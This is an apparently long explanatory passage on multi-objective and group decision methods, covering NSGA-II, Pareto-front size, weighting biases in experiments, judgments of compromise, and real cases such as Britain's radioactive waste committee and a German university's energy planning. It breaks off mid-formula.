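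The lecture tests all three, with 15 solutions each, on a front that curves inwards in places. The ranges below come from varying the number of starting points.

| Method | Running time (seconds) | Unevenness of spacing | Solutions not on the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.4 | 632 | 0 |
| Normal boundary intersection | 17.8 to 165.6 | 3.6 to 11 | 1 |
| Adaptive weighted sum | 28.1 to 289.2 | 4.3 | 0 |

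Better coverage took at least 40 times as long here, but on a front without inward curves, the slowest method took only about twice as long as the fastest. One of the course's two professors co-invented the adaptive method, so its lack of reported failures deserves an independent check.

### Sorting options into layers

Methods that use weights or thresholds produce one solution per run. Evolutionary algorithms instead keep a population of options and improve it over many rounds, called generations. The best known is NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II), which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule* (Doerr, Ivan and Krejca, 2024) describes it as by far the dominant algorithm in practice, with over 50,000 citations.

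NSGA-II starts with N random options. In each generation, it creates N new options by combining existing ones and making small random changes. It then pools the old and new options and keeps N of the 2N. Because the pool includes the old options, a good one can survive for many generations.

The algorithm first sorts the pool into layers to decide which options to keep. As an example, this section adds three plans that are used only here. Plan G scores 60 on saving and 30 on the river, plan H scores 20 and 60, and plan I scores 35 and 35. The algorithm compares every pair of plans and records, for each plan, how many others dominate it and which ones it dominates.

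| Plan | Saving | River | Plans that dominate it | Count | Count without A–E | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | none | 0 | – | 1 |
| B | 70 | 45 | none | 0 | – | 1 |
| C | 50 | 55 | none | 0 | – | 1 |
| D | 30 | 85 | none | 0 | – | 1 |
| E | 10 | 95 | none | 0 | – | 1 |
| F | 40 | 40 | B, C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 60 | 30 | B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 20 | 60 | D | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| I | 35 | 35 | B, C, F | 3 | 1 | 3 |

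Plans A to E have a count of zero, so they form the first layer. The algorithm removes them and, for each one, subtracts 1 from the count of every plan it dominates. The counts of F, G and H drop to zero, so these plans form the second layer. Plan I still has a count of 1 because F dominates it, so it goes in the third layer.

As with F and the front, a plan's layer does not measure how much people like it. Anglers give H a total of 52, twice their total for A.

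Nine plans make 36 pairs, and comparing each pair on two objectives takes at most 72 comparisons of scores. For N options and M objectives the number is

M × N(N − 1)/2

which is of order MN². Doubling the number of options quadruples the work, while doubling the number of objectives only doubles it. A pool of 2,000 options with three objectives needs about 6 million comparisons in every generation, which is easy for a computer.

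### Choosing within a layer

NSGA-II fills the N places one layer at a time until it reaches a layer that doesn't fit. From that layer it picks the options with the largest crowding distance, a measure of how far each option is from its neighbours, so that the chosen options spread along the front. For each objective, it sorts the layer by score and gives the highest and lowest options an infinite distance. Every other option gets the gap between its two neighbours' scores, divided by the layer's range on that objective. An option's crowding distance is the sum of its distances over all the objectives.

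The real algorithm keeps exactly half of its pool, but the rule works for any number. With room for seven of the nine plans, the algorithm would keep A to E and then two of F, G and H. Of these three, G saves the most and H has the healthiest river, so both have infinite distances and the algorithm would drop F.

If only four plans can be kept, the first layer is too big. The algorithm keeps A and E because they are at the ends. B's neighbours are A and C, which are 40 points apart on saving and 45 on the river. The layer's ranges are 80 and 85, so B's crowding distance is 40/80 + 45/85, or about 1.03. C and D both get 40/80 + 40/85, or about 0.97. B takes the third place, and the algorithm picks between C and D at random. It may discard D, even though D has the highest plain sum of the groups' totals, because it selects plans to cover the front and has no information about what anyone wants.

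*Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts* (2025) notes that the first non-dominated layer usually supplies the whole next population, so selection depends entirely on crowding distance.

### Trouble with three objectives

Researchers test these algorithms on artificial problems where they know the full front. In OneMinMax, an option is a string of n zeros and ones. One objective counts the zeros and the other counts the ones. Every string is on the front, since gaining a one means losing a zero, so the algorithm's task is to find all n + 1 combinations of scores. *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024) cites a 2022 proof that NSGA-II does this efficiently. If the population size N is at least four times the size of the front, the expected number of options it scores is of order N × n × log n.

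With three objectives, NSGA-II fails to cover the whole Pareto front. In *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, Zheng and Doerr (2022) used a test problem whose objectives count the zeros in the whole string, the ones in the first half and the ones in the second half. For strings of 40 digits, the front has 21 × 21 = 441 points. They ran NSGA-II ten times for 1,000 generations each, with a population of 7,056, sixteen times the size of the front. At the end, parents and offspring together covered an average of 291 of the 441 points.

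Giving NSGA-II a larger population hardly helps. Zheng and Doerr tested populations of up to 112,896 on a version with four objectives, also with 441 points, and coverage still levelled off before reaching all of them. A much simpler algorithm, which keeps every undominated option it finds, covered all 441 after scoring about 88,000 options on average. NSGA-II with its smallest population had scored 1.76 million without finishing. Zheng and Doerr also prove that with three or more objectives, and a population of any fixed multiple of the front's size, NSGA-II needs exponential time to find the whole front. They add that the simpler algorithm has little record of working well on real problems.

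The fault lies in the crowding distance. With two objectives, sorting the front by saving also sorts it by river health in reverse, so an option has the same neighbours on both. This stops being true with three. Zheng and Doerr give an example with five options and four objectives:

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
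| 2 | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Options 1 and 2 are nearly the same, and so are options 3 and 4. Option 5 is unlike any of the others, so a group that wants variety should keep it. But NSGA-II would discard it first, because its crowding distance is only about 0.08, against at least 0.98 for each of the others. Its crowding distance is small because it has close neighbours on each of the four objectives, though not always the same ones. On the first objective, for example, its score of 100 lies between 99 and 101.

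The effect is more extreme in the benchmark. When many options share a score on an objective, at most two of them get a positive distance from that objective. With three objectives and strings of 40 digits, no more than 166 of the 14,112 options in the pool can have a positive crowding distance. The rest tie at zero, so the algorithm chooses which half of the pool to delete almost entirely at random. A point on the front that only one option represents has about an even chance of being lost.

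A council doesn't need all 441 points, so losing a third of them at random might do little harm. But in the four-objective runs, the surviving options clustered around the centre of the front. A council that saw only those would miss the options that suit the people with the strongest views. Zheng and Doerr suspect that this clustering depends on the benchmark, whereas the random deletion should affect many other problems.

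### Repairs

The simplest fix changes only how the algorithm breaks ties. When many options have the same crowding distance, Doerr and colleagues select them as evenly as possible from the different combinations of scores, instead of at random. They prove that, for the three-objective problem above, a population of 607 is then enough to keep every point once the algorithm has found it. The expected time to find the whole front is at most about 96,000 generations. This bound is probably far above the real figure, but it is no longer exponential. The new rule takes about ten times as long as a random draw, but only 15 per cent as long as the sorting.

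The change also helps with two objectives. Doerr and colleagues ran both versions 50 times for each of several string lengths and population sizes. The two versions were about equally fast when the population was two or four times the size of the front, but the new version needed significantly fewer evaluations at eight and sixteen times. Its tolerance of large populations is useful because users rarely know the size of the front in advance.

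But a better tie-break only helps when crowding distances are tied. In the example with five options, option 5 alone has the smallest crowding distance, so it would still be removed first. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) replaces the distance measure with one that has proven guarantees for more than two objectives. With two objectives, it needs a population only as large as the front. The new distance takes somewhat more computation, but its complexity is of no higher order than that of the sorting.

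NSGA-III, which Deb and Himanshu Jain published in 2014, replaces crowding distance with reference points spread across the range of possible trade-offs, and assigns each option to one of them. According to *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* (2025), the algorithm goes through the reference points in turn, always choosing an option assigned to the point with the fewest survivors so far. This keeps the population spread out even when options tie on everything else. *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2025) proves that adding randomness to the choice of survivors can speed up NSGA-III exponentially.

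*On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives a time bound for NSGA-III that holds for any number of objectives, on a benchmark where the algorithm must change several digits at once to reach the ends of the front. One term of the bound is proportional to the size of the front divided by the size of the population, so the guarantee is only useful if the population grows with the front. This soon becomes impractical as objectives are added. For OneMinMax with 40-digit strings, the front has 41 points with two objectives, 441 with four and 14,641 with eight.

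These proofs all concern artificial problems with simple structures. They show which designs fail for a basic reason, but not how fast any design would run on a real water network.

### How large the front gets

Better algorithms can't prevent the front itself from growing. Suppose N options have random scores on M objectives, independent of one another and without ties. Let A(N, M) be the expected number on the front. Then

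A(N, M) = A(N − 1, M) + A(N, M − 1)/N

with A(N, 1) = 1 and A(1, M) = 1.

Both terms come from considering the option with the worst score on the last objective. It can't dominate anything, so removing it leaves the status of the other N − 1 options unchanged, which gives the first term. Every other option beats it on the last objective, so it is on the front only if no option dominates it on the remaining M − 1 objectives. On average, A(N, M − 1) of the N options are undominated on those objectives, so the probability that it is on the front is A(N, M − 1)/N, which gives the second term.

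With two objectives the formula adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For 1,000 options it gives:

| Objectives | Expected number on the front |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 6 | 270 |
| 10 | 765 |

Removing dominated options leaves a list short enough for one meeting when there are two objectives, but it removes less than a quarter of the options when there are ten. With ten objectives, non-dominated sorting also stops guiding the search, because it puts nearly every option in the first layer. Zheng and Doerr cite experiments from 2007 in which the non-dominated share of NSGA-II's population quickly rose to 100 per cent.

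Real objectives are seldom independent. If they conflict, the front is larger than the formula predicts. Six random plans with two independent objectives would have an average of 2.45 plans on the front, but the town has five because its plans mostly trade saving for river health. If two objectives tend to rise together, the front is smaller. So it helps to remove objectives that nearly duplicate each other before computing the front, rather than include every measure someone wants.

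### How the size of the group matters

The group's size affects the front only if each person counts as an objective. Suppose one resident wants the treatment works as far north as possible and another wants it as far south as possible. Moving it either way makes one of them worse off, so every site is on the front, even if everyone else in the group agrees. Without such direct opposition, the front still grows quickly as people are added. For ten people with independent random preferences over 1,000 options, about 765 options are undominated.

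The situation is different when everyone accepts the same objectives and the same direction for each. In the town, everyone prefers more saving to less and a healthier river to a sicker one. If one plan dominates another on these two objectives, it is better for every person who cares about the difference, whatever their weights. The front on two objectives therefore contains every plan that could be undominated in terms of people's utilities, however many residents there are.

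The utilities can narrow the front. If everyone's weight on saving were from 0.4 to 0.6, only B and D would remain, as they did when the town agreed on that range.

A large group should compute the front on shared objectives wherever it can. Sorting on two objectives takes the same amount of computation for a village as for a country. Treating 10,000 residents as 10,000 objectives takes 5,000 times as much and probably leaves a list nobody can use.

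### When people want a target level

This advice assumes that people agree on whether more or less of something is better, but sometimes they want an amount in between. Özer and Wolfert (2026) argue in *Ordering Is Not Deciding* that computing a Pareto front can then discard the group's best option before anyone has said what they prefer. Their examples of such objectives include staffing levels, urban density and project completion dates.

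They constructed six problems, each with two objectives and one or two people. Since a target has no fixed direction, they computed four fronts for each problem, one for each combination of maximising or minimising the two objectives. In three of the six problems, the option with the highest combined preference was on none of the four fronts.

In one of the three cases, any level of the first objective can be combined with any level of the second, so the possible options fill a rectangle. The only person involved wants the first objective as low as possible and the second at a target in the middle of its range. The best option is therefore partway along one side of the rectangle, but each front is a single corner. In another case, the options fill a disc and the person has a target for each objective, so the best option lies inside the disc, while the fronts cover only its edge.

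The third involves two people who have the same target for the second objective but opposite wishes about the first. One always wants more of it, though each increase matters less to them than the last, while the other always wants less and minds each increase more than the last. The sum of their preferences peaks somewhere in the middle, and the best option is again inside the disc. So a group can behave as if it had a target for an objective even when none of its members has one.

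The same problem can arise with the town's plans. Suppose the river score measures the water level instead of the river's health. Everyone wants the level at 40, because the meadows flood above that and boats run aground below it. Each point away from 40, in either direction, is as bad as losing 10 points of saving. F, with a saving of 40 and a level of 40, scores 40. B, with a saving of 70 and a level 5 points from 40, comes next with 70 − 50 = 20. Every other plan scores below zero.

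But F is on none of the four fronts of the nine plans. B dominates it if more is better on both objectives, and plan I dominates it if less is better on both. A dominates it if the town wants more saving and a lower level, and D dominates it if the town wants less saving and a higher level. The other eight plans are each on at least one front, so filtering the plans here removes only F, the best one.

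The criticism is valid for filters that use raw measurements, but the town can avoid it by replacing the water level with closeness to 40, an objective whose direction everyone accepts. B misses the target by 5 points, A misses it by 30, and F hits it exactly. The front is now A, B and F. It contains the best plan and is shorter than the original.

For a single decision maker, the Pareto front always contains an option with the highest possible utility, provided that utility never falls when an objective improves. Mannion and Rădulescu (2023) state this condition in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*. If the best option were not on the front, some option on the front would dominate it and so be at least as good. Özer and Wolfert's three failures all break this condition because they involve computing dominance on quantities that people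 don't simply want more or less of.

If people disagree about the target, one measure of closeness isn't enough. Suppose anglers want a level of 60 and boat owners want 40. The town can use closeness to each target as a separate objective, or compute dominance directly on people's utilities. On level alone, everyone prefers 40 to 30 and 60 to 70, so the town can rule out levels below 40 or above 60 and leave the ones in between open. The same approach works for the two people who disagree about direction. If the weights are positive, the option with the highest weighted sum of their utilities must be on the front of those utilities, because any option that dominated it would have a higher sum.

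The guarantee covers groups that choose one option together. Mannion and Rădulescu also studied a small game in which two agents choose their actions separately and receive the same scores but value them differently. An outcome is stable if neither agent gains by changing only its own action. For some non-linear utilities, they found that none of the stable outcomes was on the front. If the parties can't make a binding joint choice, the front may contain only plans that at least one party would abandon.

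Özer and Wolfert recommend skipping the front and maximising the combined preference from the start, with a method that Wolfert helped to develop. They argue that this takes no extra information, because a group eventually needs its full preferences to choose from a front. But with this method, the group must settle them before the search begins, including a weight for each person and the weight each person gives to each objective. In one of their six problems, two people have exactly opposite linear preferences about the first objective, which would cancel out if they counted equally. Özer and Wolfert therefore give one of them more weight, and note that swapping the weights would move the best option to a different front. A group that can't agree on the weights can't use the method to find out which of the two options is better, but it can still agree on a target or a direction and compute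 a front.

If a group has already agreed on weights, it makes more sense to search directly for the best solution under those weights. Timp, Yorke-Smith and Wolfert (2026), in *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with Preference-Guided Metaheuristics*, built the combined preference into an evolutionary algorithm in place of non-dominated sorting and crowding distance. They report that it beat leading Pareto-based algorithms on nine standard test problems when preferences conflicted, but that most of the advantage disappeared when preferences were aligned. Some advantage is expected, because the test scores solutions by the combined preference and only the new algorithm searches for it. Pareto-based algorithms also search regions of the front that the agreed weights would rule out, which is necessary only when a group hasn't yet agreed on weights.

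## Experiments on how people state weights and judge compromises

The town's three groups were given exact weights, but real people would have to supply their own before a group could average them, negotiate in pairs or search for the best plan under agreed weights. Researchers test whether people can do this by changing the question in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, or no effect, and checking whether the answers match.

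### Wider ranges, unchanged weights

When the engineer doubled the range of the saving scale, residents had to raise their weight on saving from 0.55 to about 0.71. In general, the wider the range an objective covers, the more weight it should get.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested whether people make this adjustment. They varied the ranges and obtained weights in two ways, by regression and by asking people directly for ratios. People adjusted too little with both methods, but the error was smaller with regression. Their index of range sensitivity is 1 if people adjust a weight fully and 0 if they don't change it. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that Von Nitzsch and Weber's results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Residents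 who made only a third of the required change would give saving a weight of about 0.60, and their favourite would still switch from B to D.

The size of the error depends heavily on the question. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Monat gives these values of the index:

| Method | What people do | Index |
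|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | Say how important each objective is | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | Compare full changes from worst to best | 0.62 |
| Trade-offs | Say how much of one objective makes up for a loss on another | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people pay more attention to ranges when a task makes them compare a change on one objective with a change on another.

People who ignore the range may still have a stable view. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, concluded from two experiments that people already have plausible ranges in mind and won't change their weights just because the list of options has changed. Monat also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron. Weights responded substantially to the range in only one, which used artificial scales for leadership and interpersonal skills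 that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. An angler who says that the river matters most may be thinking of rivers in general, which is a real opinion but not the right number to use in the weighted sum. In a group, two people who both say 0.6 may have different ranges in mind, and averaging their answers then mixes two scales.

Monat shows how this can lead to a bad decision. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars on her list cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If she scores the best car on each criterion 10 and the worst 0, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7 to 3, even though the most expensive is better on everything except price. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. But with the weights Monat gives for an index of 0.62, about what Fischer found for swing weighting,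 the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9. Monat designed the example to produce this error, and he accepts that low sensitivity often leaves the decision unchanged.

He recommends that people score options on a fixed scale, from the worst to the best they can imagine, and then say how important each objective is, in the ordinary sense. The buyer's $200 price difference would then be a small part of the scale. This fits the evidence that people have their own ranges in mind, but von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights for other ranges. A town using this method would also have to agree on what the worst imaginable river is.

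Ranges also affect purchases, so having people choose between options instead of stating weights doesn't avoid the problem. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory experiment. People bought more when price increases widened the range. He estimates that adding a seemingly irrelevant option raised the average participant's willingness to pay by about 17 per cent. This is the same error people make when stating weights. If they give price the same total weight whatever its range, each dollar counts for less when the range is wide. A very expensive plan on the town's list might therefore make the cost differences between the other plans look smaller, even if nobody would choose it.

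### Splitting an objective

Suppose the town's questionnaire replaces "river health" with "fish" and "clear water". The river is no more important than before, so the two new weights should add up to the old one.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether describing an objective in more detail changes the weight people give it. They used value trees, which are diagrams that divide general objectives into specific ones. Each tree had three objectives, spelled out in three to six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less when the researchers inferred weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an objective makes it easier to notice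 and recall.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes a different mechanism, in which people start by giving every objective the same weight and then adjust too little. Suppose residents move only halfway from equal weights to their true weight of 0.55 on saving. With two objectives, they start at 0.5 and end at 0.525, which selects B. With three (saving, fish and clear water), they start at a third and end at 0.44, which selects D. The form's designer could therefore change the residents' choice by adding a line to the form. Analysts can also use a model of this kind to estimate the bias and correct for it.

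But the effect may not be the same for everyone. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, used data from earlier experiments to show that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights and don't describe individuals. If half the people give an objective a weight of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which nobody gave.

A later experiment, in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting an objective can either raise or lower its total weight. The proposed explanation is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the objectives, and only partly how strongly they feel about them. Suppose people weigh saving money against protecting a river, and the river objective is then split into fish and clear water. They give 2 points to the first of two objectives and 1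 to the second, or 3, 2 and 1 points if there are three. Someone who ranks saving money first both times gives the river a third of the points before the split and half after it. Someone who ranks the river first, but saving money above either of its parts, gives the river two thirds before the split and half after it.

One remedy is to weigh the main objectives first, then divide each weight among that objective's parts. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (2021) tested five methods for equalizing bias, the tendency to give everything similar weights, and found that arranging objectives in a hierarchy reduced it in all five. However, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen note that earlier experiments suggested an objective gets more weight just for appearing higher in the hierarchy. Swing weighting handled ranges fairly well in Fischer's experiments, but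 in the 2021 study it showed more equalizing bias than two methods that compare objectives in pairs.

### The reference point in a trade-off question

A literature review, *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018), found that most research on biases in multi-criteria decision analysis was 15 to 30 years old.

More recent work tests trade-off questions, which did best on ranges. These questions usually compare every objective with the same one, often the most important. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, suspected that this reference objective acts as an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far enough away from. They asked each of 336 participants several versions of the questions, about choosing an apartment with three attributes. They predicted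 that using the most important attribute as the reference would raise the weights of the most and least important attributes and lower the weight of the middle one, and that using the least important would do the opposite. They found a significant anchoring effect, and a procedure that uses both references reduced it.

This shows that the combined procedure depends less on an arbitrary choice, but not that its weights are closer to the truth, because nobody knows what weights the participants "really" had. Sun and colleagues also describe experiments by Rezaei in which the right weights were known. People gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones, both with swing weighting and a method that starts from the least important attribute.

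Careful questioning can still improve a decision. In her dissertation, *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (2026), Sun reports that people's preference for the present arrangement affected the weights they gave, but that scoring and weighting step by step significantly reduced its effect on the final decision. The same procedure would help a town asking about plan F, the present arrangement.

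The town could also ask residents for weights by more than one method and treat the answers as a range. If residents give saving a weight of 0.52 by one method and 0.60 by another, B wins either way. If they give it 0.44 and 0.60, the town can't choose between B and D from those weights alone.

### Before and after discussion

People who have never thought about a trade-off may form a view only when they talk about it. *Comparing group deliberation to other forms of preference aggregation* (Murphy, Mavrommati and colleagues, 2017) recorded individuals' preferences about ecosystem services, the benefits that people get from nature, before and after seven structured group discussions. In five of the seven groups, none of the formulas the researchers tried could predict the group's result from members' earlier preferences. Members' preferences after the discussion did match the group's, at least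 when combined using rules based on rankings or consensus, though most participants said that their preferences hadn't changed much.

The participants' views changed without most of them noticing, but it isn't clear what caused the change. They may have learned from each other or repeated what the group had just agreed. Most were satisfied with the outcome, especially those who felt that others had listened to them. A group can value this satisfaction even if its weights are no more accurate.

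*Valuation of ecosystem services and social choice* (Sy, Figuières and colleagues, 2022) reports on three workshops about 20 benefits of coastal lagoons near Montpellier, held with 42 local residents. Participants listened to lectures for about an hour, filled in a questionnaire alone, then discussed the same questions in eight groups that had to reach a consensus. Because the lectures came before the questionnaire, they can't explain why the group answers differed from the individual ones.

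Each participant judged the benefits in two ways. First, they picked and ranked the six most important, and each benefit earned points for its position. They also graded every benefit on a five-step scale from "high priority" to "not a priority", and the median grade decided its place. Discussion changed the ranking more under the points method, so the apparent effect of a discussion depends partly on how people record their views.

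The researchers left out of the analysis the two of the eight groups that never agreed, so the results describe only discussions that reached agreement. About one in ten of the people invited accepted, so the participants may also have been unusually willing to talk.

This is thin evidence about weights, because the lagoon study collected rankings and grades, and neither study compared groups that saw a Pareto front with groups that had to state weights. In a related experiment described by Sun and colleagues, Buchanan and Corner (1997) gave individuals a production-scheduling problem with several objectives and two ways to search for a solution. They either started from a given solution and said which direction of improvement they preferred, or explored freely. The starting solution significantly affected the final choice with the first method but not the second. If a facilitator opens the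 town's meeting by presenting plan D and asking for improvements, the group may stay closer to D than if it had seen all five plans on the front together.

### Which compromise people judge best

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to judge compromises between others. They compared two rules, the sum of everyone's utilities and the Nash product. They call the sum "utilitarian" and the product "contractualist", after the view that a fair decision is one the parties could agree to.

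In each scenario, participants chose the "best compromise" among a health department's three proposals, which would affect three groups of equal size. Depending on the scenario, the proposals would reduce waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or add years of life. The figures in the example below show how much each group would save on a medical visit. The scenario also included a third proposal, which both rules rank last.

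| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Even | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Moore and colleagues generated all possible scenarios from the values 1, 51 and 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of the 19,657 scenarios. The researchers tested 18 of those 162, along with 11 in which the rules agreed, on American adults recruited online. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which the option with the largest sum had the largest area, a three-dimensional chart in which the option with the largest product had the largest volume, or both. Each of these four conditions had 102 participants.

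| Choice | Numbers only | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules disagree: the product's choice | 54% | 67–76% |
| Rules disagree: the sum's choice | 17% | 11–18% |
| Rules disagree: the remaining proposal | 29% | 12–16% |
| Rules agree: the choice of both rules | 42% | 64–76% |

When the rules agreed, participants who saw only numbers picked the obvious answer just 42 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing, so many probably found the task confusing. The charts helped, but even the chart designed to match the sum didn't make the sum popular. Moore and colleagues found the same preference for the product in a preregistered test that used random values from 1 to 101 and no charts.

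Why people made these choices is less clear. Leaving ties aside, the values 1, 51 and 101 allow only one kind of disagreement, the one in the example. In that case the product's choice is always the equal split, so anyone who simply likes equality would choose it too. Moore and colleagues compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product's choice where the two rules differed, but the rules never differed at two settings of the penalty. Moore and colleagues doubt that people multiply in their heads, and leave open how people reach their answers.

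The difference matters to the town because B has the largest product of gains over F, while C spreads the gains most evenly and does the most for the group that gains least. Moore and colleagues found a strong preference for the product over the rule that maximises the smallest outcome, which is some evidence for B. They cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the largest total to helping the worst-off. People seem to dislike leaving a group with almost nothing, but they don't want to give up every other benefit to raise the lowest score.

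The participants also had an easier problem than the town because they compared dollars with dollars and minutes with minutes, whereas the town has no common unit for the satisfaction of businesses and anglers. They were outsiders, with no bills or fishing of their own at stake. Surveys like this can therefore show which compromises look fair to outsiders, but not whether a business owner would accept one that raises her costs. She might agree that it is fair and still hold out for more.

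To see how often the choice of rule matters, Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing data. The rules gave different answers in only about 1.5 per cent of nearly 99,000 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists the values for and against an action, and in 0.7 per cent of cases from the Moral Machine, a large survey of moral dilemmas. They consider these figures rough because the results depend on how one turns the data into utilities.

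They also gave the scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written steps for calculating the sum or the product. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the product's proposal over the sum's even more often than people did. But in the scenarios built from 1, 51 and 101, when both rules chose the same proposal, it beat chance only with the steps for the product. With random values, it beat chance in every condition. Testing GPT-4 only where the rules disagreed would therefore have overestimated how closely it matched human judgment. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models were closer to chance. These results describe models from 2024 and earlier.

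## Weights and Pareto fronts in real public and engineering decisions

Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) had to weigh objectives for a real hazard, unlike the people in those experiments, who had no waiting times or bills at stake. The committee's members disagreed about nuclear power itself.

### Radioactive waste in Britain

In 2003 the UK government asked CoRWM what to do with about 478,000 cubic metres of the country's more dangerous radioactive waste. Opposition had already ended plans to dump waste at sea and to bury it in eastern England, and in 1997 the government had rejected an underground laboratory at Sellafield. Dietz and Morton (2011), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, report that some members had spent much of their careers in the nuclear industry while others opposed government policy on nuclear matters. (Morton had worked for the consultants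 who ran the committee's analysis.)

The main choice was between burying the waste deep underground and keeping it in storage. Supporters of burial argued that a good site would contain the waste and that no better solution was likely to appear soon. Supporters of storage thought this was overconfident and wanted later generations to be free to change course.

The committee first cut a long list of options to a shortlist. Specialists then scored each option on a set of criteria, and the committee used swing weighting to set the weights. It also collected weights from the public and interested groups. Its consultations included a national forum of interest groups, eight round tables for communities near nuclear sites, four citizens' panels and a project with 1,305 school students. The analysts used this input to decide which changes in the weights were reasonable, then checked whether those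 changes affected the ranking.

CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) reports that burial ranked above storage, by a wide margin for most kinds of waste. The highest weights generally went to safety over the first 300 years, security, the burden on future generations and flexibility. Flexibility was a main argument for storage, but its weight would have had to rise to about 35 per cent of the total for storage to win. Members therefore didn't need to agree on an exact weight for flexibility, only that it was below about 35 per cent.

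That threshold is reassuring only if the weights match what people care about. The committee also compared each option as a whole, without criteria, and found that members sometimes gave flexibility much more importance than its weight implied.

The hardest dispute was about a score, so agreeing on the weights would not have resolved it. Under "phased" disposal, the underground site would stay open for up to several hundred years before anyone sealed it. This option ranked above ordinary disposal for all but one kind of waste, mainly because specialists gave it a high score for flexibility, assuming that people could take the waste out again. Most committee members thought nobody ever would. When phased disposal was given a low score for flexibility, ordinary disposal ranked higher overall.

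The committee reached agreement by writing a new proposal. At a private meeting, one member presented a "rough strategy" with burial as the eventual aim, secure storage for the decades before it was ready, research into alternatives, and regular points at which to reconsider. The committee added that communities should volunteer to host the site and be able to withdraw up to a set point. Every member endorsed the draft in April 2006, though one recorded a "fundamental concern" that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated the long-term safety of burial. Most of the public and stakeholders who commented supported the draft, but environmental groups mostly opposed burial as the end point. Members never agreed on a recommendation about phasing. They stated that they all preferred early closure and left the question open.

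The government accepted burial as its policy in October 2006. Finding a site was harder, and in 2013 Cumbria County Council withdrew its area from the search.

*Nuclear risk management on stage*, an account by analysts who had worked on the committee's weights and scores, calls the recommendations "remarkably well-received". The case shows that people who disagree about nuclear power can weight criteria together, and that doing so can reveal where they disagree. It's unclear whether the weights produced the agreement, because the committee also spent two and a half years consulting people and wrote a package that gave supporters of storage part of what they wanted. CoRWM notes that by the late 1990s memories of nuclear accidents were fading and nuclear energy was in retreat, which made cooperation easier.

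### A university's energy supply

The Ruhr University Bochum in Germany has about 37,600 students and needs a carbon-free energy supply by 2045. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, interviewed 16 people about what that supply should achieve. The interviewees included managers, technical staff, energy experts, and representatives of students, employees, utility companies, a climate group and the state agency that owns the buildings. Their answers produced eleven measurable objectives under five headings: economic performance, environment, security of supply, feasibility, and quality of life on campus. Twelve of the 16 later stated their preferences, two of them jointly, so the study counts eleven stakeholders. No utility company took part in the second round.

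With eleven objectives, a Pareto front could contain most of the possible designs. Bergup and colleagues instead started from the cheapest design and let costs rise by 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. Within each limit, they had a computer maximise or minimise the use of certain technologies. One run might, for instance, maximise the technologies that take up the most space on campus. The runs produced 691 designs that vary widely on the stakeholders' objectives. They are not a Pareto front over those objectives, so a design outside the list might dominate one inside it.

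The stakeholders gave weights by swing weighting. They also judged hypothetical options that tested whether a good result on one objective could make up for a bad result on another, and most of them rejected the trade-offs that a weighted sum implies. The study therefore used a weighted power mean:

V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + … + wₙvₙ^γ)^(1/γ)

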